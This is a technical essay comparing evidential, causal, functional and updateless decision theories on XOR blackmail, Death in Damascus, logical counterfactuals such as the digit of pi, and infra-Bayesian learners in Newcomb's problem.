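In counterfactual mugging, the coin would have landed the same way whatever the agent's algorithm returned. Other evidence depends partly on the agent. Suppose that a homeowner hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. She gives the rumour a 1% chance of being true. A predictor who never lies and never errs finds out whether it is true, and also works out whether she would pay $1,000 if a letter asked her to. The predictor sends the letter only if one of these statements is true:

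- The house is sound, and she will pay on receiving the letter.
- The house has termites, and she will not pay on receiving it.

The letter explains this rule and asks for the money. Decision theorists call the problem *XOR blackmail*, after the logical operation "exclusive or", which requires exactly one of two claims to be true. In *Termite dilemma*, Yudkowsky objects that this isn't what people normally mean by blackmail. The predictor didn't put the termites there and doesn't threaten to do anything.

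Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, introduced the problem with an artificial agent that trades shares. The agent sees a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million, and an honest researcher who has its source code demands $100 million on the same terms. A policy of paying loses that agent $100.2 million on average, and a policy of refusing loses it $0.6 million. For the homeowner, the average losses are closer together:

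$$\text{Pay: } 0.99 \times 1{,}000 + 0.01 \times 1{,}000{,}000 = 10{,}990$$

$$\text{Refuse: } 0.01 \times 1{,}000{,}000 = 10{,}000$$

Among 10,000 owners who would pay, 100 have termites and get no letter, while the other 9,900 get letters and pay a total of $9.9 million. Among 10,000 who would refuse, 100 also have termites, and only those 100 get letters. Being willing to pay doesn't prevent termites, but among owners who get a letter, every payer has a sound house and every refuser has termites.

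### Before or after the letter

If we merge the prediction into the arrows, the net has six of them:

- Termites → Letter
- Algorithm node → Letter
- Letter → Payment
- Algorithm node → Payment
- Termites → Loss
- Payment → Loss

The naive recipe is to update on everything observed and then set the algorithm node. The letter is a descendant of that node, and the recipe leaves unclear what should happen to an observation that the node helped to produce.

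Suppose that the owner initially gives herself a 50% chance of paying if a letter comes. The letter changes her probabilities as follows:

| Response to a letter | House | Before the letter | After the letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | Sound | 49.5% | 99% |
| Pay | Termites | 0.5% | 0% |
| Refuse | Sound | 49.5% | 0% |
| Refuse | Termites | 0.5% | 1% |

The chance of termites is still 1%, but termites and refusal are now perfectly correlated, because the letter is their common effect. The slippery pavement linked rain and the sprinkler in the same way. In *The Chances of Choices*, Stern calls evidence about something downstream of one's own choice "exotic". He points out that when an agent has such evidence, the Markov condition no longer guarantees that an intervention is independent of the things it doesn't affect.

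One way to finish the calculation is to set the node first and then condition on the letter. Once the output is "refuse", only a house with termites can receive a letter:

$$P(\text{termites} \mid \text{letter},\, do(O=\text{refuse})) = \frac{0.01}{0.01} = 1$$

$$P(\text{termites} \mid \text{letter},\, do(O=\text{pay})) = \frac{0}{0.99} = 0$$

Refusing therefore seems to lose $1,000,000 and paying only $1,000, so the agent pays.

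The other way is to use the letter first, to infer the chance of termites, and then hold that chance fixed while setting the node:

$$P(\text{termites} \mid \text{letter}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.01}{0.5 \times 0.99 + 0.5 \times 0.01} = 0.01$$

No path of arrows leads from the algorithm node to the termites, so the probability of termites is 1% whether the algorithm outputs "pay" or "refuse". The expected loss from refusing is $10,000. The expected loss from paying is $11,000 if the agent assumes that the letter would have come anyway. If the agent recomputes whether the letter would have come, the loss is $10,990, because a payer with termites never gets the letter and so pays only in the 99% of cases without termites. Paying loses more under both calculations, so the agent refuses.

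The 50% prior matters less here than the corresponding prior did with transparent boxes. The letter should raise the chance of termites to 50% for an owner who was 99% sure she would refuse, and lower it to about 0.1% for one who was 90% sure she would pay. Both owners still do better by refusing. The only exception is an owner who was already certain to refuse. For her the letter proves that there are termites, and if she recomputes the letter, she loses exactly $1,000,000 with either output.

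### Two questions about a wet pavement

The two calculations are distinct in Pearl's framework. An *interventional* query with evidence is about what is likely after an intervention, given something observed afterwards. A *counterfactual* query is about what would have happened if some variable had been different, given an observation of the actual world.

In the summer pavement example, if someone turns the sprinkler off and then finds the pavement wet, it has certainly rained. If they instead find it wet without knowing why, there is about a 46% chance that it rained, and so that the pavement would have been wet even with the sprinkler off. The answers differ because in the second case the sprinkler may have been on and made the pavement wet.

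The answer to the interventional question is to pay the predictor, and the answer to the counterfactual one is to refuse. Hebbar explains in *Operationalizing FDT* (2026) that causal decision theorists don't usually have to choose between the two questions, because the effects of a physical act are still in the future and nobody has observed them yet. But an algorithm node can have descendants in the past, which the agent may already have observed.

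The choice affects other problems too. The table compares four ways of handling an observation, with the homeowner's 50% prior and with transparent boxes when the large one is full:

| Treatment of the observation | Loss from paying / refusing | The letter | Transparent boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set the output, then condition on the observation | 1,000 / 1,000,000 | Pay | Both boxes |
| Infer the causes, then set the output and keep the observation | 11,000 / 10,000 | Refuse | Both boxes |
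| Infer the causes, then set the output and recompute the observation | 10,990 / 10,000 | Refuse | One box, unless the agent was nearly sure it would take both |
| Never condition on the observation | 10,990 / 10,000 | Refuse | One box |

Yudkowsky's TDT recomputes whatever lies downstream of the output, so it belongs in the third row. Updateful FDT is harder to place. MacDermott and colleagues give its formula as $E[U \mid do(A), x]$ and say that the theory intuitively disagrees with EDT about the letter. But if the formula is read as an ordinary interventional query in a logical graph, it belongs in the first row and recommends paying, as EDT does. Only the second row gives both the refusal they expect and their verdict on transparent boxes.

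### Good news for a thousand dollars

An EDT agent conditions on both the letter and its own act, so it compares a certain loss of $1,000 with a certain loss of $1,000,000, and pays. Soares and Fallenstein regard this as a serious flaw, because anyone who can predict an EDT agent can take its money by arranging for it to receive good news. They borrow the phrase "managing the news" from David Lewis, who used it to criticise EDT.

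EDT can recommend paying even if the predictor is imperfect. If it forecasts the owner's response correctly 90% of the time, the chance of termites under EDT is 0.1% if she pays and 8.3% if she refuses, and that difference is worth more to her than the $1,000. With these stakes, EDT recommends paying whenever the predictor's accuracy is above about 51.3%.

Critics of EDT prefer this case to the smoking lesion because the tickle defence doesn't apply to it. Unlike the lesion, the termites don't influence the owner's choice. Her choice and the termites are correlated because both helped determine whether the letter came, and examining her motives can't remove that correlation. *Functional Decision Theory* adds that Jeffrey's ratifiability doesn't help either, because an evidential agent who is sure she will pay is still content to pay.

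An evidential theorist can answer that, among people holding a letter, those who pay are $999,000 better off. But before any letter arrives, a binding promise to refuse is worth up to $990 to the same theorist, and updateless EDT recommends refusing even without such a promise. The case therefore counts against conditioning on the act and the letter together, and someone could stop conditioning on the letter without becoming a causal theorist.

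CDT refuses. Whatever chance of termites the owner infers from the letter, it is the same for both acts, and paying costs $1,000 more.

### Functional decision theory

FDT also refuses, but for a different reason. Let $P$ be the agent's probabilities, $G$ a graph of both causal and logical dependences, $x$ what the agent has observed, and $V$ the value of the outcome. *Functional Decision Theory* defines the theory's recommendation as

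$$\text{FDT}(P,G,x) = \arg\max_a E\left[V \mid do(\text{FDT}(P,G,x)=a)\right]$$

On the right-hand side, $\text{FDT}(P,G,x)$ names the node in the agent's own graph that represents what this procedure returns given these inputs.

Like TDT, FDT sets the output of a computation, but it treats observations differently. In the formula, the observation $x$ appears only in the name of the node. Whether an agent sees a letter therefore determines which node it sets, but doesn't change the probability of anything. An agent following the formula pays the counterfactual mugger, although TDT's recomputation couldn't change the result of the mugger's coin toss. The 2017 conference version of *Cheating Death in Damascus* accordingly describes FDT as a successor to TDT and a generalisation of Dai's updateless theory. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version that sets a whole policy at once, as UDT1.1 does,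 though they think the difference matters only when several agents are involved.

(Their paper makes a slip on this very point. In its analysis of transparent boxes, the displayed formula still conditions on having seen a full box. The sums that follow it correctly leave that condition out.)

For the letter, let $t$ be the chance of termites before any letter arrives. Setting the response to "pay" brings a letter, and a payment, only if the house is sound. Setting it to "refuse" never brings a payment. The expected losses are

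$$\text{Pay: } 1{,}000{,}000\,t + 1{,}000\,(1-t)$$

$$\text{Refuse: } 1{,}000{,}000\,t$$

Refusing is better by $1{,}000(1-t)$ for any $t$ below 1. The calculation assumes that $P$ already includes the predictor's rule, but the owner learns that rule from the letter. The same difficulty arose with the mugging.

Levinstein and Soares calculate this slightly differently in *Cheating Death in Damascus*. They count a payer's loss as $1,001,000 if there are termites, which gives an average loss of $11,000 instead of $10,990. But a payer with termites receives no letter, and so doesn't pay the $1,000. The $10 difference doesn't affect the verdict.

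A causal agent and a functional agent who both refuse to pay disagree about what would have happened if they had paid. The causal agent thinks the letter would still have come and it would have been $1,000 poorer. If the house has termites, this supposes that an infallible predictor made a mistake. The functional agent thinks no letter would have come. *Functional Decision Theory* takes the causal agent's answer as a sign of what goes wrong with CDT elsewhere, although the answer does no harm here.

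### Death's appointment book

Because CDT handles the letter well, Levinstein and Soares need other cases to argue against it. In one, Death tells a man in Damascus, "I am coming for you tomorrow." Death, who always predicts correctly, has already predicted whether the man will be in Damascus or Aleppo. The man values his life at $1,000, and both cities are free to reach. A stranger offers to sell him, for $1, a truly random coin that Death can't predict.

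In a case devised by Arif Ahmed, the agent will certainly die without the coin and has an even chance of living with it. But CDT treats Death's location as independent of the agent's choice, so one of the two cities always seems to offer at least a 50% chance of survival, worth $500 or more. Tossing the coin is worth only $499, so CDT declines it.

Levinstein and Soares add a case in which the best option is *dominated*, meaning that another option is better wherever Death is. The man can also climb Mount Olympus. If he dies there, he talks with the gods, which is worth $500 after the cost of the climb, but if he survives there, he is $1 worse off. CDT rules out Olympus because, with Death's location held fixed, Damascus or Aleppo always pays more, so the man goes to one of the cities and gets nothing. FDT and EDT both recommend the climb.

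Levinstein and Soares conclude that the letter refutes EDT, that Death's appointments refute CDT, and that FDT survives both. Schwarz replies in *On Functional Decision Theory* that committed defenders of each theory don't accept that their theory fails in these cases. He knows of no case in which CDT, properly stated, gives an answer he would call wrong. The argument therefore rests on intuitions about Death and termites. I find the case with the random coin the most persuasive, because the man can work out in advance that following CDT's advice will kill him.

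### An ordinary blackmailer

Schwarz's main criticism concerns ordinary blackmail. In the version from *Functional Decision Theory*, a blackmailer has started a program that will publish damaging information unless the victim pays her $1,000. Publication would cost the victim $1,000,000. She starts the program only if she predicts that the victim will pay. Agents that follow EDT or CDT pay, but an agent that follows FDT refuses even after receiving the demand, because agents that refuse are rarely blackmailed.

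If the blackmailer wrongly targets a refuser with probability $e$, refusing loses an average of $1{,}000{,}000e$, so FDT refuses as long as $e$ is below 0.1%. (The paper has the agent refusing at 0.09% and paying at 0.011%. The second figure must be a misprint for 0.11%.)

Schwarz imagines someone who can avoid ruin by paying a reliable blackmailer $1 and will never be in this position again. He thinks it would be insane not to pay, because the victim can't choose never to have been blackmailed. He grants that neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises. The LessWrong user dxu replied that the description doesn't say whether the person facing the demand is real or only part of the blackmailer's prediction, and that a person who refuses is probably the latter. Schwarz answered that he is sure he is real.

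Schwarz also disputes the claim that FDT agents do better. They are blackmailed less often, but among people who are being blackmailed, those who follow CDT lose far less. He prefers to compare how well theories do across many decision problems, however each problem came about. The termite letter shows that this test needs careful wording. Among people who have received the letter, payers lose much less than refusers, yet on Schwarz's own theory one should refuse. For refusers to come out ahead, he has to compare people whose houses are in the same condition. A functional theorist will then ask why the comparison should also hold the blackmailer's forecast fixed, and a causal theorist will answer that the victim can't change the forecast, just as the recipient of the letter can't change whether the house has termites.

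He also objects that FDT can evaluate an act entirely by situations in which nobody performs it. Refusing blackmail looks good because of worlds where no demand arrives. He recommends that Yudkowsky and Soares stop describing this as what would happen if the agent refused, and say instead that the agent supposes its theory's output to be "refuse". The $10 discrepancy in the termite sums illustrates his point. The higher figure comes from assuming that a payer always pays, and the lower one from allowing that an owner with a policy of paying may never get to carry it out. His suggestion makes the theory clearer without changing its recommendations, but the agent must still suppose something mathematically false.

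Schwarz's example *Procreation* applies the same reasoning to the agent's own existence. A man is deciding whether to have children, which he knows would make him miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT's output were "don't", he might never have been born, and he would rather be miserable than not exist. FDT therefore tells him to have children. His existence, like the letter, is evidence that the output of his own decision procedure helped to produce. A man with the same father who followed CDT would stay childless and be happier.

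One commenter replied that the story contradicts itself if every ancestor was in the same position, because the first ancestor had no such reason to have children. Schwarz answered that he meant the links to be reliable but not certain, and that he still couldn't see any statistical sense in which FDT does better here.

Yudkowsky and Soares claim success for FDT only in *fair* problems, where the outcome depends on nothing but the agent's behaviour in the problem at hand. They admit that they can't yet define fairness precisely. A game that punishes anyone who acts like a copy of an FDT agent will hurt FDT agents, so they would compare the result with how CDT agents do in the same game with a copy of a CDT agent. By that standard, the proper comparison in *Procreation* is with men whose fathers followed CDT, most of whom would never have been born. Schwarz thinks such standards are tailored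 to FDT. A causal theorist would call even Newcomb's problem unfair, because the payoff depends on what is already in the box.

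## A number on the box: how an agent could know which computations are linked

In every problem so far, we drew the graph's arrows from facts stated in the problem, such as that the predictor had worked through the agent's program or that two machines ran the same code. An agent in the real world would have to find these arrows for itself. Links between computations are harder to find than ordinary causes, because nobody can run an experiment on a mathematical fact.

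A commenter on *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* described a version of Newcomb's problem that shows the difficulty. Just before choosing, the agent receives a slip of paper with a large number on it. The predictor picked a prime number if it put the million in the closed box, and a composite number if it left the box empty. Suppose that the predictor is perfect, the number is 8,051, and the agent can't see at a glance whether that is prime. If it takes one box, 8,051 must be prime, and if it takes both, 8,051 must be composite. Yet the agent surely can't decide whether 8,051 has factors. (It is 83 × 97, so an agent that gets this slip is going to take both boxes.)

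Yudkowsky, who remembered the puzzle from Martin Gardner, replied that the agent controls how the number came to be on the slip, but not whether it is prime. His graph has roughly these arrows:

- Algorithm node → Forecast
- Forecast → Money in the closed box
- Forecast → Test that the number must pass
- Test that the number must pass → Number on the slip
- Facts about primes → Number on the slip

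If the agent's output had been different, the predictor would have used the other test and written down another number. The facts about primes have no arrow into them, so they stay as they are.

Two side bets show why this matters. One pays $2,000,000 if the number on the slip is composite, whatever that number is. The other pays the same if 8,051 is composite. The first bet is a good reason to take both boxes, since that output leads the predictor to write a composite number, but the second is not. Once the agent has read 8,051 on the slip, it knows that the bets will either both win or both lose, and it can tell the bets apart only by recomputing what would have been on the slip.

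The agent's skill at arithmetic matters too. An agent that can factor the number knows whether the closed box is full, as if the box were transparent. If it follows naive TDT, it then takes both boxes. The predictor foresees this, so the agent leaves with a thousand dollars. An agent too slow to factor the number takes one box and leaves with a million dollars.

### A digit of pi

The slip is easy to handle because, in the story, the forecast came first and the number second. Without such a story, the agent needs a rule for deciding which computations depend on its own. Drescher (2010), in *A problem with Timeless Decision Theory (TDT)*, reports asking Yudkowsky for that rule. Yudkowsky answered that a computation D depends on a computation C if supposing different outputs for C lets us infer something new about D's output, given what we have proved so far. In the simplest case, each possible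 output of C determines D's output exactly. He expected cases where C's output only partly determines D's, which would include imperfect predictions, to be harder, and suggested that the theory might use probabilities for D in those cases.

Drescher's counterexample uses transparent boxes. The predictor has an infallible simulation of how the agent would respond to a full box. It also picks a very large number *i* at random, tells the agent what *i* is, and computes whether the *i*th digit of pi is zero. The agent can't compute the digit and gives a 10% probability to its being zero. The predictor fills the large box if either the agent would take one box on seeing a million dollars or the digit is zero, but not both.

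| Agent's response to a full box | Digit is zero (10%) | Digit is not zero (90%) |
|---|---|---|
| Takes one box | Box is empty | Box is full |
| Takes both boxes | Box is full | Box is empty |

Suppose the agent sees a full box. If it takes one box, it can infer that the digit isn't zero, and if it takes both, it can infer that the digit is zero. By Yudkowsky's definition, the digit therefore depends on the agent's decision. An agent that cares enough about the digit being zero will take both boxes to make it zero. This is a mistake, because nobody has any choice about the digits of pi.

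Dai worked out the cost in the discussion below the post. Let a zero be worth a billion dollars to the agent, and let it take both boxes whenever the large one is empty. Before the agent sees anything, the two responses to a full box have average values of

$$\text{One box: } 0.1 \times 1{,}000{,}001{,}000 + 0.9 \times 1{,}000{,}000 = 100{,}900{,}100$$

$$\text{Both boxes: } 0.1 \times 1{,}001{,}001{,}000 + 0.9 \times 1{,}000 = 100{,}101{,}000$$

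The digit adds a hundred million to each total, so it doesn't affect the choice. Taking one box is better by $799,100 because it leads to a full box nine times as often. UDT ranks responses by these averages, so it takes one box.

Some readers were not convinced. One pointed out that everybody who sees a full box and takes both boxes gets the money and the zero, and asked why he shouldn't choose to be one of those people. Drescher answered that if the reader were going to take both boxes, the large one would probably be empty, even though he can see that it's full.

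This problem has the same structure as the termite letter, with the digit in place of the termites and the full box in place of the letter. A TDT agent could refuse to pay when it received the letter because no arrow ran from its output to the termites. But Yudkowsky's definition treats any inference between computations as a dependence. The agent can infer the digit from its own choice, so the definition adds an arrow from its output to the digit.

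### Learning mathematics by looking in a box

Yudkowsky accepted that the example showed part of the theory was unfinished, and he saw two ways to complete it. One was to work out which mathematical facts make others true and draw a graph of them. The other, which he preferred, was to treat mathematical knowledge differently when it comes from observing the physical world. Seeing a full box is the only way the agent knows that exactly one of the two statements is true. The box should therefore be a physical node, with arrows into it from the simulation and from the digit. Changing the agent's output then changes the simulation and the box, but not the digit.

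Drescher doubted that anyone could draw this line. If a computer proves a theorem and prints the result, a person who reads the printout has learned mathematics by looking at a physical object, and TDT should let her use the theorem. But the predictor could simulate the whole universe from its starting conditions, establish that the large box ends up full, and tell the agent this as a mathematical fact about the universe's program. The agent could then draw the bad inference about pi from pure mathematics, without looking at anything.

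Yudkowsky then proposed a more specific rule. Whenever the agent's computation finishes running somewhere in the physical world, the modeller draws a boundary around the result and treats everything that uses the result as its physical descendant. He admitted that this looked "a bit ad-hoc", but said that without some such rule a decision ends up linked to everything, including the price of fish. For example, suppose a machine that has simulated the agent announces that either the agent will take one box or it is raining in Oslo, but not both. The agent's choice now carries information about the weather there, and by the original definition it would seem to control the rain.

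The rule also handles a puzzle about the prisoner's dilemma, in which a reliable predictor tells the agent that the agent and Agent X will make the same move. Whether the agent's choice controls X's depends on whether someone had to finish the agent's computation to discover the match. If the predictor ran both players and compared their moves, X might be a piece of paper with "Defect" written on it, and cooperating won't change what is on the paper. If instead the agent compared the two programs and proved that they return the same output, without finding out what that output is, its choice does control X's.

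One commenter thought the agent should cooperate in both cases, because the announcement leaves only two possible results, mutual cooperation and mutual defection. Another answered that if the predictor had announced that your answer would match some digit of pi, you still couldn't choose the digit. I find this answer convincing when X is a paper, but it doesn't help an agent that doesn't know whether X is a paper or a copy. That agent would need a probability for each.

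### Why proofs don't fit a Bayes net

The other repair is a graph of which mathematical facts make others true, but proofs don't behave like causes. In the chain Fire → Smoke → Alarm, the smoke screens off the fire from the alarm. If a proof goes from A to B to C to D, however, someone who knows A and has followed the proof is certain of all four statements. Screening off is a relation between uncertain things, so the intermediate steps have nothing to screen off.

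Someone who hasn't followed the proof may be unsure of every statement after A, but she can't infer from the order of the steps how her uncertainties are related. Suppose she knows A and C but doesn't yet see how to get from C to D. In a causal chain, A would give her no further information about D, but in mathematics there may be a short argument straight from A to D, and she may find it first. Each new proof can change which statements are informative about which others, so she would have to keep redrawing the graph.

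The arrows also need a direction, and logic doesn't provide one. "678 × 987 = 669186" and "669186 ÷ 987 = 678" imply each other, and neither seems to cause the other. If we draw arrows both ways, the graph has a cycle. A commenter on Drescher's post added that a graph of everything a theory implies would usually be infinite, and that it isn't clear what an intervention on it would mean.

Mathematicians nevertheless seem to understand some claims of this kind. Yudkowsky's example was the proof that the Taniyama conjecture implied Fermat's Last Theorem, which mathematicians cared about a great deal even before anyone knew whether the conjecture was true. In classical logic, "2 = 1" implies Fermat's Last Theorem just as validly, but nobody cared about that implication. People can distinguish informative implications from empty ones, and no theory explained how they do it.

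Yudkowsky compromised by keeping two layers. The agent's mathematical beliefs would form a web of inferences that run in both directions, and its physical beliefs would form an ordinary Bayes net underneath. To consider an output, the agent would first draw its mathematical conclusions in the web and then carry the results along the arrows of the net. Anything it learned by observing a consequence of its own output would have to stay in the net. Yudkowsky had conceded in an earlier exchange with Dai that he didn't have a good formal theory of logical uncertainty and had only added a few simple inferences to causal graphs.

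Drescher asked why TDT would need the Bayes net at all. If a device could work out what would follow if a computation had a different output, it could directly determine whether "one box" leads to a million dollars. Dai said this was basically the approach he had taken with UDT.

But Drescher found the same gap in UDT. In Dai's model of the boxes, the world is a program that calls the agent's code in two places, once for the prediction and once for the real choice. Another program could describe the same physical events but have the predictor examine a separate piece of code that happens to return the same answer. UDT takes one box in Dai's version and both boxes in the other. Dai replied that a real agent would consider every possible world program and look for the places where its own code appears. This helps when the predictor has a literal copy of the code, but if it has only something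 equivalent, the agent must still decide what counts as equivalent.

### Searching for proofs

Soares and Fallenstein examined two ways to make such suppositions precise. One sets the value of the algorithm node in a graph of causal and logical connections. They thought this graph would be much harder to build than a causal one, because the agent has to find algorithms in a world made of molecules. It would have to recognise its own algorithm even if someone had rewritten it in another programming language or disguised it. It would also have to account for imperfect copies. An opponent in the prisoner's dilemma might match the agent's move 80% of the time and do the opposite otherwise, so the graph would also need a node for whatever decides between the two. Other opponents might rely on a rough model of the agent that doesn't include its code.

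The second approach does without a graph. If the whole environment is a program, then logic alone may establish what happens when the agent follows a given policy. Let $A()$ be the agent's program, which returns a policy, and let $E()$ be the environment's program, which returns an outcome. *Proof-based UDT* works as follows:

1. Take the best possible outcome $o$.
2. For each policy $\pi$ in turn, check whether the standard axioms of arithmetic prove "if $A() = \pi$, then $E() = o$".
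3. Return the first policy for which there is a proof.
4. If there is none, repeat with the next best outcome.

For example, a researcher has a copy of the agent's source code and a virus that, if released, will cost the agent $150 million unless it pays $100 million. He will release the virus only if he is confident that the agent will pay. The procedure returns "refuse" because refusing provably leads to the agent's best outcome, which is to lose nothing. If the agent were going to pay, the researcher would foresee this and release the virus. The proof establishes that the researcher's copy is linked to the agent's choice, so nobody has to tell the agent about the link.

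The procedure isn't meant to run on a real computer, because checking whether a proof exists requires a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can tell whether any program will stop. The procedure also works only when a policy provably leads to a definite outcome, which rules out most situations that involve chance.

It has a worse problem with policies the agent won't choose. Suppose High, Med and Low lead to outcomes worth 3, 2 and 1, and the agent is a trivial program that always returns Low. We can prove in arithmetic that this program doesn't return Med. The statement "if it returns Med, the outcome is worth 3" is then provable too, because its first half is provably false. If the procedure checks Med before High, it will pick Med as the best policy, although Med is worth only 2.

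The failure doesn't occur when the procedure evaluates itself. If the procedure picked a policy because there was a proof in arithmetic that it wouldn't, the proof's conclusion would be false, which can't happen if arithmetic is consistent. Soares and Fallenstein, who credit this analysis to Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, regard it as a trick that leaves the underlying question open. It isn't clear what it would mean for a program that can only return Low to have chosen High, or how complicated a program must be before the question makes sense.

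To deal with chance, an agent could use probabilities instead of proofs and condition on $A() = \pi$. But this brings back the problem of dividing by zero whenever the agent knows that it won't follow $\pi$.

Being better at predicting can also be a disadvantage. In a game that Slepnev described in 2011, a person and a UDT agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives the number of dollars they wrote. Otherwise both get nothing. The person expects the agent to predict her number and adjust to it, so she writes 9. The agent simulates her, sees the 9, correctly proves that 1 is its best reply, and writes 1. She earns $9 even though she can't predict the agent in any detail, while the agent earns $1 because it treated her number as fixed.

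### Putting events in a different order

Scott Garrabrant, another researcher in agent foundations, traces these difficulties to the concept of time. Causal arrows run from earlier to later, but in Newcomb's problem we want to think of the decision as coming before the filling of the boxes, although physically it comes after. This suggests a second, logical kind of time, and combining the two orders creates loops. Two programs like Slepnev's, which each cooperate because they can prove that the other will, form another loop, since each one's cooperation seems to cause the other's.

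Garrabrant hopes to remove the loops by separating things from simplified models of them, which come earlier. An agent plans by modelling the consequences of an act, so the model comes first, then the act, then the actual consequences. In Newcomb's problem, an abstract version of the choice comes before the predictor fills the boxes, and the physical choice comes afterwards. For the two programs, an abstract proof of cooperation comes before either program runs.

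Pearl's graphs don't easily allow this order. A summary is normally a function of the details, just as an average is a function of the numbers that go into it, so the natural arrow runs from the details to the summary. Garrabrant's examples need the opposite arrow. A modeller could draw it that way, but could then compute the summary again from the details and add it as another node. The graph would contain two nodes that always have the same value, one before the details and one after, and no one could tell from the probabilities which was which.

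One reader suggested that the two nodes differ in the role they play in the model, or that they could share a logical cause. Either answer still leaves open who decides the roles or draws the cause. Garrabrant's later work on finite factored sets, an alternative to Pearl's graphs, grew out of this problem. In his argument about time, he offers a better kind of graph but deliberately does not address how an agent could find it by learning the logical order of events.

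### Learning from rewards

An agent might avoid the problem by ignoring graphs and repeating whatever has brought high rewards. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) studied *value-based* reinforcement learners, which estimate from experience how much reward each action brings and favour the action with the highest estimate. They proved that, in environments that respond to the learner's policy as well as to its actions, such a learner can settle only on a *ratifiable* policy, one that uses only actions that are best given how the environment responds to that policy. In some environments it can't settle on the best policy. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) builds on this result.

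Newcomb's problem shows how this happens. In the version that Aryal and colleagues use, the open box holds $1, and the closed box holds $10 if the predictor expects one-boxing. The learner takes one box with probability $p$, and the predictor reads this probability but doesn't foresee the individual act. If the predictor is perfect, it fills the closed box with probability $p$, so the average payoffs of the two actions are

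$$\text{One box: } 10p \qquad \text{Both boxes: } 10p + 1$$

Whatever $p$ is, taking both boxes pays a dollar more than taking one. A learner that usually takes one box will notice this whenever it experiments, and will take both boxes more and more often. As it does, the predictor fills the closed box less often, and both actions pay less. The only ratifiable policy is to take both boxes every time, which earns $1 a round, while always taking one box would earn $10.

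If the predictor could foresee each act, including the experiments, one-boxing would always bring $10 and two-boxing $1, and the learner would soon prefer one-boxing. So what it learns depends on whether the predictor forecasts its policy or its acts, and the learner has no way to represent that difference.

In some problems, such a learner can't settle on a stable policy. Suppose Death chooses between Damascus and Aleppo with the same probabilities as the traveller. The only ratifiable policy is to visit each city half the time, but a learner that nearly always goes to the city with the higher estimate can't keep to this. Once it favours Damascus, Death is usually there, so Aleppo begins to look safer and the learner switches. Death is then usually in Aleppo, so the learner eventually switches back.

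### Planning for the worst case

The agents that Aryal and colleagues built choose among policies instead of estimating the value of each action. They are based on *infra-Bayesianism*, a theory that Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel began to publish in 2020. An ordinary Bayesian assigns a probability to every hypothesis, but an infra-Bayesian agent may also have *Knightian* uncertainty, where it considers several hypotheses possible without assigning them probabilities. It then judges each policy by how well it does under whichever of those hypotheses is worst for that policy.

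The basic component is an *affine measure*, which consists of a probability distribution $\mu$ over histories, a scale $\lambda$ and an offset $b$. It gives a payoff function $f$ the value

$$a(f) = \lambda\, E_\mu[f] + b$$

The agent's beliefs are a set $\Psi$ of these measures. The value of a policy is the lowest value that any measure in the set gives it, and the agent picks the policy with the highest value. If the set has only one member, the agent behaves like an ordinary Bayesian.

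Suppose one slot machine pays out with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and another with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. An unknown process, possibly a hostile one, picks new probabilities within these ranges each time. The agent always plays the second machine, which guarantees an average of at least 0.4. A Bayesian has to choose a prior first. With an even prior it also plays the second machine, but with a different prior it might play the first.

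The offset $b$ matters when the agent makes an observation. A Bayesian agent discards the branches that the observation rules out. An infra-Bayesian agent instead adds the value of those branches to the offset, so that its later choices agree with its original plan. In counterfactual mugging, the agent would still count the value of the heads branch after the coin landed tails. A policy of paying would have an offset of 500,000 from heads, plus −500 from tails, for a total of 499,500, while a policy of refusing would total zero.

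A final step rescales the measures so that a payoff of zero has a value of zero. Whether the agent pays in the mugging can depend on how it does this. It would pay if it applied the same rescaling to every policy, but if it rescaled separately for each policy, the 500,000 would vanish and the agent would refuse.

These agents can learn. In one experiment, one of two slot machines paid out 70% of the time and the other 30%, but in "risky" worlds the better machine occasionally lost the player 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent learned about the payout rates in the ordinary way but did not assign a probability to the world being risky. When 99% of worlds were risky, its catastrophe rate was 4%, compared with 65% for a Bayesian agent that started out 99% sure the world was safe. A Bayesian agent with the correct prior did exactly as well as the infra-Bayesian one. When 99% of worlds were safe,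 the infra-Bayesian agent's caution made it do worse. Its median loss, compared with a player who knew everything, was 39.6, while a Bayesian agent with the correct prior lost 0.4.

### The score on Newcomb's problem

For Newcomb's problem, Aryal and colleagues used the $1 and $10 boxes and varied the predictor's accuracy $\alpha$ from 50% to 100%. If the agent takes one box with probability $p$, the predictor expects one-boxing with probability $(2\alpha - 1)p + (1 - \alpha)$. The agent's average reward is then

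$$10\left[(2\alpha - 1)p + (1-\alpha)\right] + (1-p) = (20\alpha - 11)\,p + 11 - 10\alpha$$

This rises with $p$ when $\alpha > 0.55$ and falls with $p$ when $\alpha < 0.55$. The agent compares a range of values for $p$ and picks the best.

| Predictor's accuracy | Average reward for always taking one box | Average reward for always taking both | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 6 | Both boxes |
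| 55% | 5.5 | 5.5 | Any |
| 90% | 9 | 2 | One box |
| 100% | 10 | 1 | One box |

Over 1,000 simulated episodes, the agent consistently chose the best policy and earned about as much as the formula predicts. Aryal and colleagues conclude that it takes one box for the correct reason, whereas an EDT agent takes one box without representing the causal structure of the problem.

But the programmers gave the agent that reason. Its model of the world already contained the payoffs, the predictor's accuracy and how the forecast depends on the policy, and the paper acknowledges that the agent had nothing to learn. The formula for the forecast plays the same role as an arrow from the agent's policy to the prediction. Because the agent has no uncertainty about the world, it has only one case to consider, so the worst case is also the average. Any agent that maximised the same formula over policies would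 have scored the same, including one that followed updateless CDT.

The theory's distinctive feature would matter if the agent didn't know how good the predictor was. Suppose it knows only that the accuracy is between 50% and 90%. Always taking one box would earn at least $5 a round on average, with the minimum at 50% accuracy. Always taking both would earn at least $2, with the minimum at 90%. The infra-Bayesian agent would instead toss a fair coin in each round, because with $p = 0.5$ the accuracy cancels out of the formula and the average reward is $5.50 however good the predictor is. It could therefore count on that average without knowing whether its choice and the forecast were linked, but against a 90% predictor it would earn $3.50 a round less than an agent that knew they were.
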